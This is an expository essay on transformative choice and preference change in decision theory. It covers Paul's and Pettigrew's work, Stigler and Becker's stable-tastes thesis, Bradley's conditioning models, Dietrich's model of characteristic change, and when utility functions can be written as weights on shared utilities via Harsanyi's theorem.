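# Transformative choice, and whether different utility functions are different weights on shared utilities

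## What is a transformative choice, and why does expected utility theory not settle it?

A transformative choice is a decision whether to undergo an experience that will change the chooser, including what she cares about. Standard examples are becoming a parent, emigrating, joining the army and training for a new profession. According to the theory of rational choice, people should act on what they believe and value, but in these cases what a person values depends on what she does. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that decision theory avoided this difficulty for most of its history by assuming that preferences stay the same. The subject took its present name from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces parts of it to earlier work, including Edna Ullmann-Margalit's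 2006 discussion of "big" decisions.

### Two kinds of transformation

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she can learn only by having it, typically what it is like. Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* uses the example of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never eaten it must decide whether to bet on a coin flip. She wins a slice of toast with Vegemite if the coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. She knows how much she would mind losing the pound, but not how much she would value the toast, because that depends largely on a taste she does not know. She therefore lacks one of the utilities she needs to calculate the bet's expected utility. Eating the toast probably won't change her values, though.

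An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core values or preferences. Pettigrew gives the deliberately simplified example of a man without children who is deciding whether to adopt. He values time with friends more than time with family. Adopting would give him much more family time and much less time with friends, so by his present values he should not do it. If he does adopt, his priorities will reverse, and by his later values he will have chosen well. He may know all of this beforehand. His problem then is that he has two conflicting sets of utilities, not that he is missing any.

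Paul uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences that both teach a person what they are like and change what she cares about, as she explains in her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019). She holds that the first often leads to the second. Her model case, in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, is an offer of painless conversion into a vampire. Friends who have accepted recommend it warmly, but no human can know what it is like, and the friends now have the preferences of vampires. Her main real case is having a first child. *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that a choice for or against parenthood is not rational if it rests on projections of what having a child would be like.

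Some writers go further and hold that the person who existed before such an experience does not survive it, so she cannot choose it out of self-interest in the ordinary way. In what follows, "self" means a person at one time, with the values she holds at that time, and does not imply this view.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An outcome is a description of how things turn out, full enough to include everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities summing to 1; getting an outcome for certain counts as a lottery too. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

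EU(L) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₙU(xₙ).

U is an agent's utility function if she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

The idea that each agent has her own utility function came late. In the history Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, Pascal valued a gamble at the average sum of money it would pay. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's wealth, and he used the same formula for everybody. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dropped the single formula in 1944. They proved that an agent has a utility function whenever her preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms. Her ranking must be complete (she can compare any two lotteries), transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), and continuous (if B lies between A and C, some mixture of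 A and C is exactly as good as B). It must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a mixture of A with a third lottery to the same mixture of B with that lottery.

Continuity also lets us measure utility. We assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome o in between, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having o for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for o is p.

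The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and this is why preferences never single out one utility function. Take any U that fits an agent's preferences, multiply it by a positive number a and add a constant b. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, its expected utility goes from EU(L) to a·EU(L) + b, and the order of the lotteries stays as it was. Nothing looser will do. Suppose that U and V both fit her preferences, and let p be the probability that the gambling test yields for outcome o. Both functions must respect her indifference:

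U(o) = p·U(best) + (1 − p)·U(worst)

V(o) = p·V(best) + (1 − p)·V(worst)

The p is the same in both lines because it depends on her preferences, not on which function represents them. Both functions therefore place o the same fraction of the way from worst to best, so V is U with a different zero and unit. A transformation that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change preferences involving gambles. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 10, 8 and 2, the middle one for certain is preferred to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, which has an expected utility of 7.6. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in order, but the gamble's expected utility is now 71.2 and the middle outcome's utility is 64, so the gamble is preferred.

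Utility, like temperature, is measured on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of a learner driver who assigns 8 to passing the test after practising and 2 to failing without practice. Doubling both numbers and adding 1 gives 17 and 5, which represent the same preferences equally well, so it makes no sense to conclude that the driver values the first outcome four times as much as the second. Ratios of differences are meaningful, because if one difference in utility is twice as large as another, it remains so on every permissible scale. But the zero and unit can be chosen separately for each agent and each self, so the theory alone gives no meaning to the claim that an outcome with utility 6 for one self is better for her than an outcome with utility 4 is for another.

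### What the numbers record

Philosophers disagree about what a utility function represents. Constructivists think preferences come first, and that an agent has a utility function only in the sense that her choices, or her dispositions to choose, fit the pattern the function describes. Realists think the function records how strongly she values things, and that those strengths help explain her preferences. The gambling test therefore defines utility for constructivists, while realists treat it as a usually reliable but fallible measure. Strohmaier and Messerli report that the behavioural view long dominated, especially in economics, although they favour the mental one.

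The two views are not as sharply divided as their labels suggest. Buchak distinguishes whether preferences define utility from whether utility is psychologically real, and notes that a functionalist can say yes to both. A realist also need not suppose that people have particular numbers in their heads. As Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* explains, most decision theorists treat only what the permissible scales have in common as meaningful, and a realist about desire can do the same.

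The choice between the two readings matters because the problem of changing values nearly disappears if constructivism is correct. The philosopher Sarah Moss raised this objection to Pettigrew. She argued that a person's present utilities already cover everything she cares about now, including how much consideration she wants to give to her later values, so she only has to consult her present utilities. Pettigrew concedes that this would be right if constructivism were. He rejects constructivism because he wants a theory that a person can use while deliberating, and people who are deliberating or defending a choice appeal to what they believe and value as reasons for their preferences.

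The reply seems right, because a summary of a person's preferences can't help her if the preference she needs is the one she is still trying to form. But realists must explain what, apart from her choices, makes it true that she values something to a certain degree. Pettigrew gives a reasonable but imprecise answer by pointing to the other effects that strength of desire has on the mind. Stronger desires bring stronger hopes and disappointments, and a willingness to take greater risks.

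A realist needs two notions of a utility function, while a constructivist needs only one. A local utility function represents what one self values. A decision utility function, which Pettigrew calls "global", is the one a person should use for a choice, given all her local utilities. The two coincide if her values never change. Otherwise, how they are related is an open question, and Pettigrew proposes that the decision function is a weighted average of the local ones.

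### Aneri's two jobs

Pettigrew's leading example is Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her local council's conservation service. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and the police job very little, so conservation suits her current values better. But people tend to take on values that fit their work. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and the job will then suit her well.

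Pettigrew assigns Aneri's utilities for the jobs directly. They are 3 for the police and 5 for conservation now, and would be 10 and 1 after police training. The version below keeps his story but uses different numbers, also illustrative, to show where the utilities come from. Each job gets a score between 0 and 1 on two features, conformity and self-direction. A feature is a respect in which outcomes differ and which a person may value. Aneri's present weights are 0.55 for conformity and 0.45 for self-direction. After police training they would be 0.8 and 0.2. Her utility for a job is the weighted sum of its scores.

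| | Conformity | Self-direction | Utility now | Utility after police training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.66 |
| Conservation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.62 |

For instance, the current figure for the police is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.485. The ranking reverses when the weight on conformity exceeds 0.75, and police training would raise Aneri's weight above that threshold.

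Neither self is irrational. Under expected utility theory, the present self's utility function implies that she should prefer conservation, and the later self's implies that she should prefer the police. But the theory takes one utility function as given and has no rule for choosing between two, so it does not determine which one Aneri should use today. This would still be true if she were uncertain about the change. She could allow for a 30% chance that the training will not change her weights, but she would still need a utility function to combine with that probability.

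Asking which job she would later be glad to have chosen does not settle the choice, because she would be glad of either. Joining the police would lead her to rank the police first, while going into conservation would leave her weights unchanged, so she would rank conservation first. Comparing the figures across the table's last two columns does not settle it either. Police work at 0.66 by her later values looks slightly better than conservation at 0.645 by her present ones, and Pettigrew presents the case this way. But multiplying the later function by 0.9 would leave the preferences it represents unchanged while lowering the police job to 0.594. The comparison is meaningful only if the two selves share a scale, and their preferences over lotteries do not determine one.

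Both of Aneri's selves use the same two scores, C for conformity and S for self-direction. Her utility function is 0.55C + 0.45S now and would be 0.8C + 0.2S later. C and S are shared utilities, a fixed set from which both of her local utility functions are built. The two formulas form a weights representation, which expresses each self's function as a weighted sum of the shared utilities plus a constant, here zero. If all differences in values had this form, within one life or between people, a change of values would only change how much weight a person gives to things she could recognise all along, and selves in conflict would differ only in a few numbers.

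It is not obvious that every change of values is a change of weights, as Aneri's is. A parent often comes to value one particular child, who did not exist when the choice was made, above any other child she might have had. If we say that her concern for this child was there from the start with a weight of zero, it is hard to think of a change that would not count as a change of weights, and the claim risks being empty. We therefore need to ask whether every change of values can take this form, and what makes the form more than notation.

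Sometimes the form is enough to determine what Aneri should do. Suppose the council offered her a third post that scored 0.5 on conformity and 0.05 on self-direction. Both of the other jobs score higher on both features, so any positive weights rank the third post last, and she can turn it down without deciding which self's weights to use. But C is higher for the police and S is higher for conservation, so the choice between those two jobs depends on which of her two sets of weights she uses.

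## Do tastes really change, or only what satisfies them?

Aneri's problem would disappear if her values stayed the same. Perhaps she wants the same thing before and after police training, and the training changes only which job gives it to her. In economics, Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) proposed that people's tastes are stable over time and much the same from one person to another. The title is a Latin proverb, "there is no disputing about tastes", which usually means that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker used it to mean that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, because both are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

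On this view, an economist who sees two people behave differently, or one person change her ways, should look for a difference in how much money, time and skill they have, or in how much of each their options require, rather than attribute the behaviour to taste. Stigler and Becker thought no one could prove the thesis directly. They defended it by offering explanations, with tastes held constant, of four kinds of behaviour that people usually explain by changing tastes: addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion.

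### Music and heroin

In the traditional theory of the consumer, a household's utility depends on the goods it buys. In Stigler and Becker's theory it depends on "commodities" that the household produces for itself, such as music appreciation or social distinction:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

Each commodity Zᵢ has a production function, whose inputs are market goods, the household's time, its members' skills and experience, and anything else that matters. Nobody sells commodities, so they have no market price, but each has a shadow price, which is the time and money the household needs to produce one more unit. Two households with the same utility function can live very differently because their shadow prices differ. For example, one may need much less time and money than the other to produce music appreciation.

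The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a person hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this with a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and Z is everything else. Her appreciation depends on the time she gives to music and on her music capital, the training and experience that let her hear more in it. Past appreciation adds to this capital, which makes each hour of listening more productive. The shadow price of appreciation therefore falls as she listens, so she consumes more of it. Listening now also saves her time later, which lowers the current shadow price. Stigler and Becker infer that young people will spend more time on music than they would if listening built up no capital.

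A made-up example shows how this can look like a change of taste. Suppose a listener has ten free hours a week, spends t of them on music, and gets S units of appreciation from each hour of music, where S is her music capital. Ignoring the investment value of listening, her utility is √(S·t) + √(10 − t), which is highest when t = 10S/(1 + S). If S is 1, she listens for 5 hours a week. If years of listening have raised S to 4, she listens for 8. Her utility function is still the one she started with, though her friends would say she had come to like music more.

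Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and using heroin runs down the user's "euphoric capital", so later doses produce less euphoria. The shadow price of euphoria rises, and she consumes less of it. But if her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls proportionately less than the price rises, she needs more heroin to produce even the smaller amount. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, although people usually suppose that the addiction causes the inelastic demand. They also predict that a tax will only slightly reduce addicts' consumption if the addiction is harmful, but will reduce it much more if the addiction is beneficial, like addiction to music.

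These predictions are testable, so the model is more than a new vocabulary. But they depend on particular assumptions about how capital builds up and how demand responds to price. Confirming them would support those assumptions more than the claim that everyone has the same utility function. Stigler and Becker nearly concede this when they write that they have partly translated "unstable tastes" into variables in the production functions. They even call their hypothesis "trivial", because it amounts to advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They also leave open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later sorted the effects of past experience and social influence into two stocks, personal and social capital.

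An economist can adopt all this as a research policy without believing it is literally true of anyone. But a person facing a transformative choice needs to know whether there is something she will go on valuing, and what it is.

### The Unchanging Utility Solution

Pettigrew examines the idea as an answer to the chooser's question and calls it the Unchanging Utility Solution. He begins with a case it handles well. On Monday, a friend offers to bring you a tub of ice cream on Friday, either lemon sorbet or dark chocolate. You enjoy lemon more at the start of the week and chocolate more by the end, so you should clearly ask for chocolate. We can explain why without supposing that your values will change. You value the pleasure of eating equally all week, and only the flavour that gives you more of it changes. Similarly, someone who prefers £10 to $10 on Monday, and $10 to £10 on Friday because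 the exchange rate has moved, values purchasing power on both days.

To calculate the utility of a whole course of events, we measure how much the person gets, at each moment, of the thing she always values, and then combine the results, for instance by adding them up. Suppose lemon would give you 8 units of pleasure on Monday and 5 on Friday, and chocolate 6 on Monday and 9 on Friday. Lemon followed by chocolate comes to 17, and chocolate followed by lemon to 11, although the flavours are the same. The method also works for Pettigrew's character Erik. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably not enjoy it then, so he should decline. Pettigrew accepts the method in these cases, and his own theory allows for them.

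It is harder to say what Aneri values throughout. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting what she prefers or endorses, and that police training changes what she endorses. This may seem only to move the problem, because if endorsing something is a way of valuing it, her values do change, and if it is not, we still need to know how to choose when what we endorse will change. Pettigrew thinks this difficulty is only apparent, because the method for the ice cream still gives an answer. For each moment of Aneri's career, we ask how far her experience then gives her what she endorses then, and we add up the results. He objects instead to the answers this method gives.

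One objection is that the method puts too much emphasis on getting what you want when you want it. Chinara is deciding whether to write a novel. While writing, she would care a great deal about having written one and very little about the process. Once she had finished, she would no longer care much. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it, because every day she would be working towards what she then values most. But the novel brings her almost nothing under the Unchanging Utility Solution, because the book never exists at a time when she wants it. Suppose the writing takes 24 months, and a month of free evenings would otherwise be worth 1 unit to her. The months of writing contribute nothing, so writing the novel leaves her 24 units worse off.

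In a footnote, Pettigrew considers a reading of the solution that avoids this result. At each moment, we could count how much Chinara values the whole course of events, and not only how much she values that moment. If in each of the 24 months she rates the life with the novel 10 units above the life without it, free evenings included, those months contribute 240 units in favour of writing. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because it is a special case of his own view. Chinara's local utilities change, but her decision utilities stay the same, since they are the sum or unweighted average of all the local ones. However, a defender who adopts this reading concedes a lot, because it allows that values change and keeps only the rule for combining them constant.

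Pettigrew's other objection is that the solution makes it too easy to choose a change of values, because it gives no weight to what Aneri values now. On the figures used earlier, police work has a utility of 0.66 by the values she would then have, and conservation has 0.645 by the values she would keep. If the two figures are on one scale, the solution requires her to join the police. The further her values would have to move, the stronger the case becomes. Her utility for police work is 0.1 + 0.7w, where w is the weight she would then give to conformity. It passes 0.645 when w reaches about 0.78, and it would be 0.8 if the training left her with no interest in self-direction. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to undergo any change that left your later values better satisfied. He does not want present values to have a veto either, because people would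 then be stuck with the values they happen to have.

A defender might reply that Aneri is making the mistake Pettigrew's brother made about broccoli. He refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. But his only objection was the taste, and learning to like broccoli would have removed that objection. Aneri's case is like his if she wants self-direction only because it makes her working days satisfying. If she thinks that directing her own work is worth something whether or not she will later miss it, the training would take away something she values, and the satisfaction she would get afterwards would not replace it. The Unchanging Utility Solution assumes that a person cares about everything in the way she cares about the flavour of ice cream, which is implausible when applied to many of the reasons people give for choosing a career or having a child.

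### Information, beliefs and desires

Even if some values change, many apparent changes of preference are changes of belief. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) compares three models of how preferences change. He takes Becker's thesis to be that we can explain behaviour in general as maximising expected utility with fixed and universal tastes.

In the classical conditioning model, only the agent's information changes. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of choosing wine to take to a dinner party. He prefers white if his hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat, so he telephones to find out. If the answer is fish, he now simply prefers white, but he already had that preference conditionally. In the Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the agent's prior beliefs can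 also change, but his fundamental desires stay the same. Bradley might come to think fish more likely without learning for certain what is for dinner. In the generalised conditioning model, fundamental desires can change too, as they would if he lost his liking for white wine with fish.

Becker's thesis needs only the first two models, so the question is whether we ever need generalised conditioning. It uses Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns a probability p and a desirability v to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. A partition is a set of propositions, or cells, exactly one of which is true. Suppose that an experience changes how desirable the agent finds the cells A₁, …, Aₙ but leaves her beliefs and desires conditional on each cell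 as they were. Writing p* and v* for the new functions, Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, states Bradley's rule for the new desirability of any proposition X:

v\*(X) = Σᵢ [v(X & Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p\*(Aᵢ | X)

Now let X be a single possible world w, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. The world belongs to just one cell, Aₖ. Given w, that cell has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so only one term of the sum is left. And since w already includes Aₖ, "w & Aₖ" is just w. The formula becomes

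v\*(w) = v(w) + cₖ, where cₖ = v\*(Aₖ) − v(Aₖ).

The new utility of a world is its old utility plus a constant for its cell. We can rewrite this with indicator functions. Let Iₖ(w) be 1 if w is in Aₖ and 0 if it is not. Then

v\* = v + c₁I₁ + … + cₙIₙ.

This is a weights representation in which the shared utilities are v and the n indicator functions. The agent's weight on v stays at 1, while her weights on the indicators change from 0 to c₁, …, cₙ. The constants also distinguish a change of desire from a change of belief. When an agent only learns that a proposition is true, Bradley's rule adds the same constant to every world that is still possible, which just moves the zero of her utility scale. Her fundamental desires change if different cells get different constants.

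Aneri's change fits the formula. Training would raise her weight on conformity by 0.25 and lower her weight on self-direction by the same amount, so her utility for a job would change by a quarter of the job's conformity score minus its self-direction score. This adds 0.175 to her utility for the police job and subtracts 0.025 from her utility for the conservation job. The cells are therefore groups of jobs with the same difference between the two scores, and her preferences within a cell are the same before and after training.

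But describing the change by cells is much less compact than describing it by features. If jobs have a hundred different gaps between their two scores, we need a hundred constants to record the effect of a single shift of 0.25 from one weight to the other. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley shows that generalised conditioning can produce any change in an agent's beliefs and desires, given some partition. If there are finitely many worlds, we can put each world in its own cell and choose the constant that gives the right sum. So we learn nothing about a person from the bare fact that a change in her values is a change of weights on indicator functions. We do learn something if there are few cells, or if we had a reason to pick them before we knew how her values would change.

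Grüne-Yanoff also points out that the rule does not determine what else a person should change when one preference changes. In his example, someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She could move Chinese to the top, move Afghan to the bottom, or reverse the whole list. All three rankings fit the new preference, and the rule can't be used to choose between them because it starts from the new desirabilities. Grüne-Yanoff thinks a person should make no more changes than she has to, and he proposes adding a measure of how similar the old and new rankings are.

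A defender of Becker's thesis might try to explain every apparent change of desire as a change in information. She could say that Aneri always wanted whatever work would satisfy her, and that police training taught her that conformity does. This kind of explanation is right in some cases, such as Bradley's example of a person who comes to prefer red wine to white because he has learned that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack. In other cases, it credits a person with far too many beliefs in order to keep her desires constant. Before she started training, Aneri would need a probability for every set of tastes she might end up with, including tastes she had never imagined. With ten features and five possible weights for each, there are 9,765,625 such sets. Franz Dietrich and Christian List avoid the need for these beliefs with a model in which the features that motivate a person can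 change.

Bradley observes that someone who discovers the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily may change his attitudes in ways that have nothing to do with what he learned. Conditioning covers only the rational effects of what he learned. Many transformative experiences are like this. A new parent learns facts about looking after a baby, but she also loses sleep and falls in love with the child, and a list of the facts would not have had the same effect on her. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that fundamental preferences sometimes change, and that new information does not explain every case.

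### How an experience moves a taste

Bradley's formula shows what follows once the desirability of the cells has changed, but not how much a given experience will change it. *Modelling change in individual characteristics* (Dietrich 2012) models how experiences change a characteristic, which can be anything that varies in a person, such as a taste for wine, sympathy for a partner or a weight on conformity. The level of the characteristic at a given time is the person's state, and a revision rule determines how each experience changes that state.

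Such a rule needs more than the state. Dietrich imagines a very altruistic person who becomes selfish after a bad experience of other people. If she had had a good experience first, she might have stayed just as altruistic but more firmly so, and the bad one would then have made her only moderately selfish. Her state before the bad experience is the same in both cases but the result is different, so Dietrich applies the rule to her "constitution", which includes the state and whatever else affects how she will respond.

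In his linear model, a constitution is a state s with a strength x, and an experience pulls the person towards some state s′ with a strength y. Afterwards her state is the weighted average (xs + ys′)/(x + y), with strength x + y. Suppose that Aneri's weight on conformity is 0.55 with strength 2, and that police training pulls her towards 0.9 with strength 5. Her new weight is (2 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.9)/7 = 0.8, with strength 7. A second, identical course of training would take her only to about 0.84, because her outlook is now more settled.

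Dietrich compares this model with others by means of three axioms:

- **Attraction**: each experience pulls everyone towards one particular state, wherever they start.
- **Indoctrination**: if a person has the same experience over and over, her starting point matters less and less, and so does any single experience that comes afterwards.
- **Attraction-Consistency**: if two experiences pull towards the same state and one pulls harder on some person, it pulls harder on everyone whom the two affect differently. A parallel condition applies to how strongly people in the same state resist an experience.

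Dietrich proves that if Attraction, Indoctrination and a technical condition on the range of possible experiences hold, the order of two experiences does not affect the state towards which they jointly pull a person. With Attraction-Consistency and a few more technical conditions, the linear model is the only one possible, apart from relabelling. Dietrich notes that these results support using a simple model, but also show what we must give up if we think the order of experiences matters.

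I would expect the second reading to matter more than the first for real changes of values, except that, as Dietrich himself notes, the axioms leave out a good deal.

The effects of an experience never fade in his framework. Attraction is also a very demanding condition if a person's state has several dimensions, because an experience must then move her proportionately in all of them. As Dietrich says, a Bach concert may change someone's taste for Bach without changing her taste for bananas. Aneri's case avoids this difficulty only because her two weights sum to 1, so one number describes both.

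### Different circumstances or different weights

Dietrich's framework covers both changes that Becker would accept and changes that he would not. In one application, a consumer's taste for wine or classical music depends on what she has consumed before, but her ranking of complete consumption histories, including their effects on her taste, stays the same throughout her life. In another, that ranking itself depends on her state. This lets us distinguish a person who has the same wants in different circumstances from one who has the same wants with different weights.

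We may not be able to tell which she is from her behaviour in a single period. The listener's weekly utility was √(S·t) + √(10 − t), so when her music capital S goes from 1 to 4, it changes from √t + √(10 − t) to 2√t + √(10 − t). We can describe her equally well as someone with a constant taste who has become better at listening, or as someone whose weight on √t, a shared utility for time spent on music, has gone from 1 to 2. On either description, she spends 5 hours a week on music before the change and 8 after.

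The descriptions come apart when we ask her to compare whole situations, skill included. This is an extended preference, because it ranks having one set of tastes in one situation against having another set in another. Consider 5 hours a week with a skill of 1, and 8 hours with a skill of 4:

| | 5 hours, skill 1 | 8 hours, skill 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant taste, both selves | 4.47 | 7.07 |
| Changed weights, earlier self | 4.47 | 4.24 |
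| Changed weights, later self | 6.71 | 7.07 |

If her taste is constant, both selves use the same function and agree that the second situation is better. She then has a reason to acquire the skill, and there is no disagreement for a theory of changing selves to resolve. If her weights have changed, the earlier self prefers the first situation and the later self prefers the second. The figures in the last two rows are also not on a common scale.

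Erik passes this test for constant taste. At thirty and at ninety he can agree that a life with a theme-park trip at ninety is worse than one without it, because at both ages he wants the trip only if he will enjoy it. Aneri may well fail the test, because her present self can know exactly how contented she would be in the police and still rank that life below one in conservation, while the police officer she would become would disagree.

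## When can different utility functions be written as different weights on the same utilities?

Aneri's present self and the police officer she may become both score jobs for conformity and self-direction, and they differ only in how much weight they give each score. Any group of people fits this pattern if we can choose the shared utilities after seeing everyone's preferences. If we have to choose them beforehand, a person fits only if her preferences meet a condition that follows from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

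Suppose there are m outcomes and n agents, who may be different people or different selves of one person. Agent i has the utility function uᵢ. A weights representation consists of k shared utilities v₁, …, vₖ, together with weights and a constant for each agent, such that for every outcome x

uᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁v₁(x) + … + wᵢₖvₖ(x) + bᵢ.

The constant bᵢ only sets the zero of the agent's utility scale, and the equation holds for expected utilities whenever it holds for outcomes.

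### Shared utilities made to fit

If we can choose the shared utilities freely, we can always write different utility functions as different weights on them. As in Bradley's rule with one world to a cell, we can use an indicator function for each outcome and let the agent's weight on it be her utility for that outcome. Aneri's utilities for the police job, the conservation job and the earlier third post, which scored 0.5 on conformity and 0.05 on self-direction, are 0.485, 0.645 and 0.2975 now. After police training they would be 0.66, 0.62 and 0.41. Calling these her weights on "being the police job", "being the conservation job" and "being the third post" only renames her utilities. If some utilities are negative, we can avoid negative weights by moving the zero of each agent's scale to her worst outcome.

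We usually need fewer shared utilities than this. We can write each agent's utilities as a list of m numbers and subtract her utility for the last outcome from every entry to remove the constant. Aneri's lists become (0.1875, 0.3475, 0) now and (0.25, 0.21, 0) later. The rank r of a set of lists is the largest number of lists we can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here r is 2, since neither list is a multiple of the other. In general, r is at most n, the number of agents, and at most m − 1, because the last entry is always zero.

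If weights can be negative, r shared utilities are enough, because we can pick r independent lists as the shared utilities and write every other list as a weighted sum of them. Fewer than r are not enough, because weighted sums of k lists have rank at most k.

Requiring non-negative weights can mean we need one more shared utility. Suppose two agents are exactly opposed, so that one has utility function u and the other −u. The rank is 1, but any single shared utility with a positive weight for the first agent would need a negative weight for the second, so we need both u and −u.

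One extra shared utility is always enough to avoid negative weights, however many agents there are. Given r independent lists e₁, …, eᵣ, we add e₀ = −(e₁ + … + eᵣ). These r + 1 lists sum to zero, so raising an agent's weights on all of them by the same amount leaves her utilities unchanged, and we can raise the weights until none is negative. For instance, if r is 2 and an agent's list is 3e₁ − 2e₂, adding 2 to each weight rewrites it as 5e₁ + 0e₂ + 2e₀.

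The extra shared utility is necessary exactly when there is no pair of lotteries that all the agents, leaving out any who are indifferent between everything, strictly rank the same way. If there is such a pair, the agents' lists all lie on the same side of some plane, and we can enclose them in a cone whose r edges are the shared utilities. If there is no such pair, some weighted sum of the agents' lists is zero, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. This is impossible with only r shared utilities, because they would have to be independent, and non-negative sums of independent lists never cancel. Both of Aneri's selves prefer conservation to the third post, so two shared utilities are enough for the three jobs. If only the police and conservation jobs were available, her selves would have exactly opposite preferences, and she would still need two shared utilities although the rank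 would be 1.

We can also count how much the claim rules out. Apart from the constants, n agents have n(m − 1) utilities. A representation with k shared utilities has nk weights and k(m − 1) values of the shared utilities to adjust, but k² of these adjustments are redundant, because we can replace the shared utilities with k independent combinations of them and change the weights to match. The number of restrictions left over is

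n(m − 1) − nk − k(m − 1) + k² = (n − k)(m − 1 − k),

provided that k is no larger than n or m − 1. For 100 people, 20 outcomes and 2 shared utilities, this comes to 98 × 17 = 1,666 restrictions on 1,900 numbers, so it would be remarkable if the claim were true. For two selves and two shared utilities, it comes to zero. Any two selves fit, because we can use their own utility functions as the shared ones, with weights of 1 and 0 for one self and 0 and 1 for the other. So we learn nothing about Aneri from the fact that her two selves are different weightings of two shared utilities, unless we had a reason to pick conformity and self-direction in the first place.

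### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that the shared utilities are fixed. Harsanyi considered a society whose members all have preferences that fit expected utility theory. He found that if society's preferences fit the theory too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. The same result holds if we read the members' functions as the shared utilities v₁, …, vₖ and society's function as the utility function u of a single agent.

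In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses the modern version into one theorem with three Pareto conditions. Applied to a single agent, the theorem reads as follows.

| Condition on the agent's preferences | What follows about u |
|---|---|
| She is indifferent between two lotteries if they are equally good on every shared utility | u is a weighted sum of the shared utilities plus a constant, with weights of any sign |
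| She finds p at least as good as q if p is at least as good on every shared utility | The same, with weights that are zero or positive |
| In addition, she strictly prefers p if it is also better on at least one | The same, with weights that are all positive |

The middle row is the Pareto condition, and the last row is strong Pareto. The converses are easy to check. For example, an agent with non-negative weights can't prefer q to p if p is at least as good on everything she gives weight to. So a group of agents has a representation with non-negative weights on given shared utilities exactly when each of them satisfies the Pareto condition, even if they disagree about everything else.

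The proof starts from the difference between two lotteries, d = p − q, where p and q are lists of probabilities over the same outcomes. The entries of d sum to zero. Conversely, any list of numbers that sums to zero is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. We put the positive entries in one lottery and the negative entries, with their signs flipped, in the other, then scale them so that each lottery's probabilities sum to 1. For any function f on outcomes, let f·d be the sum of f(x)d(x) over all outcomes. This is the expected value of f under p minus its expected value under q.

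To prove the first row, let d be the difference between u and its closest approximation by a weighted sum of the shared utilities plus a constant. Because the approximation is the closest, d is perpendicular to each vⱼ and to the constant vector. The entries of d therefore sum to zero, so d is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. These lotteries are equally good on every shared utility, because d is perpendicular to each vⱼ. By assumption the agent is indifferent between them, so u·d = 0. But u·d = d·d, since d is perpendicular to the approximation, and d·d is the sum of the squares of the entries of d. So d is zero, and u equals the approximation.

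For the second row, let K be the set of all functions that we can write with non-negative weights and any constant. K is closed and also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If u were not in K, a hyperplane would separate them, so some list d would have u·d < 0 and f·d ≥ 0 for every f in K. K contains every constant function, positive or negative, so the entries of d must sum to zero. K also contains every vⱼ, so vⱼ·d ≥ 0. After scaling, d is therefore the difference p − q between two lotteries, where p is at least as good as q on every shared utility but the agent prefers q, which violates the Pareto condition. By a similar argument, strong Pareto guarantees that for each shared utility there is a representation in which its weight is positive and the others are not negative. Averaging these k representations gives one in which every weight is positive.

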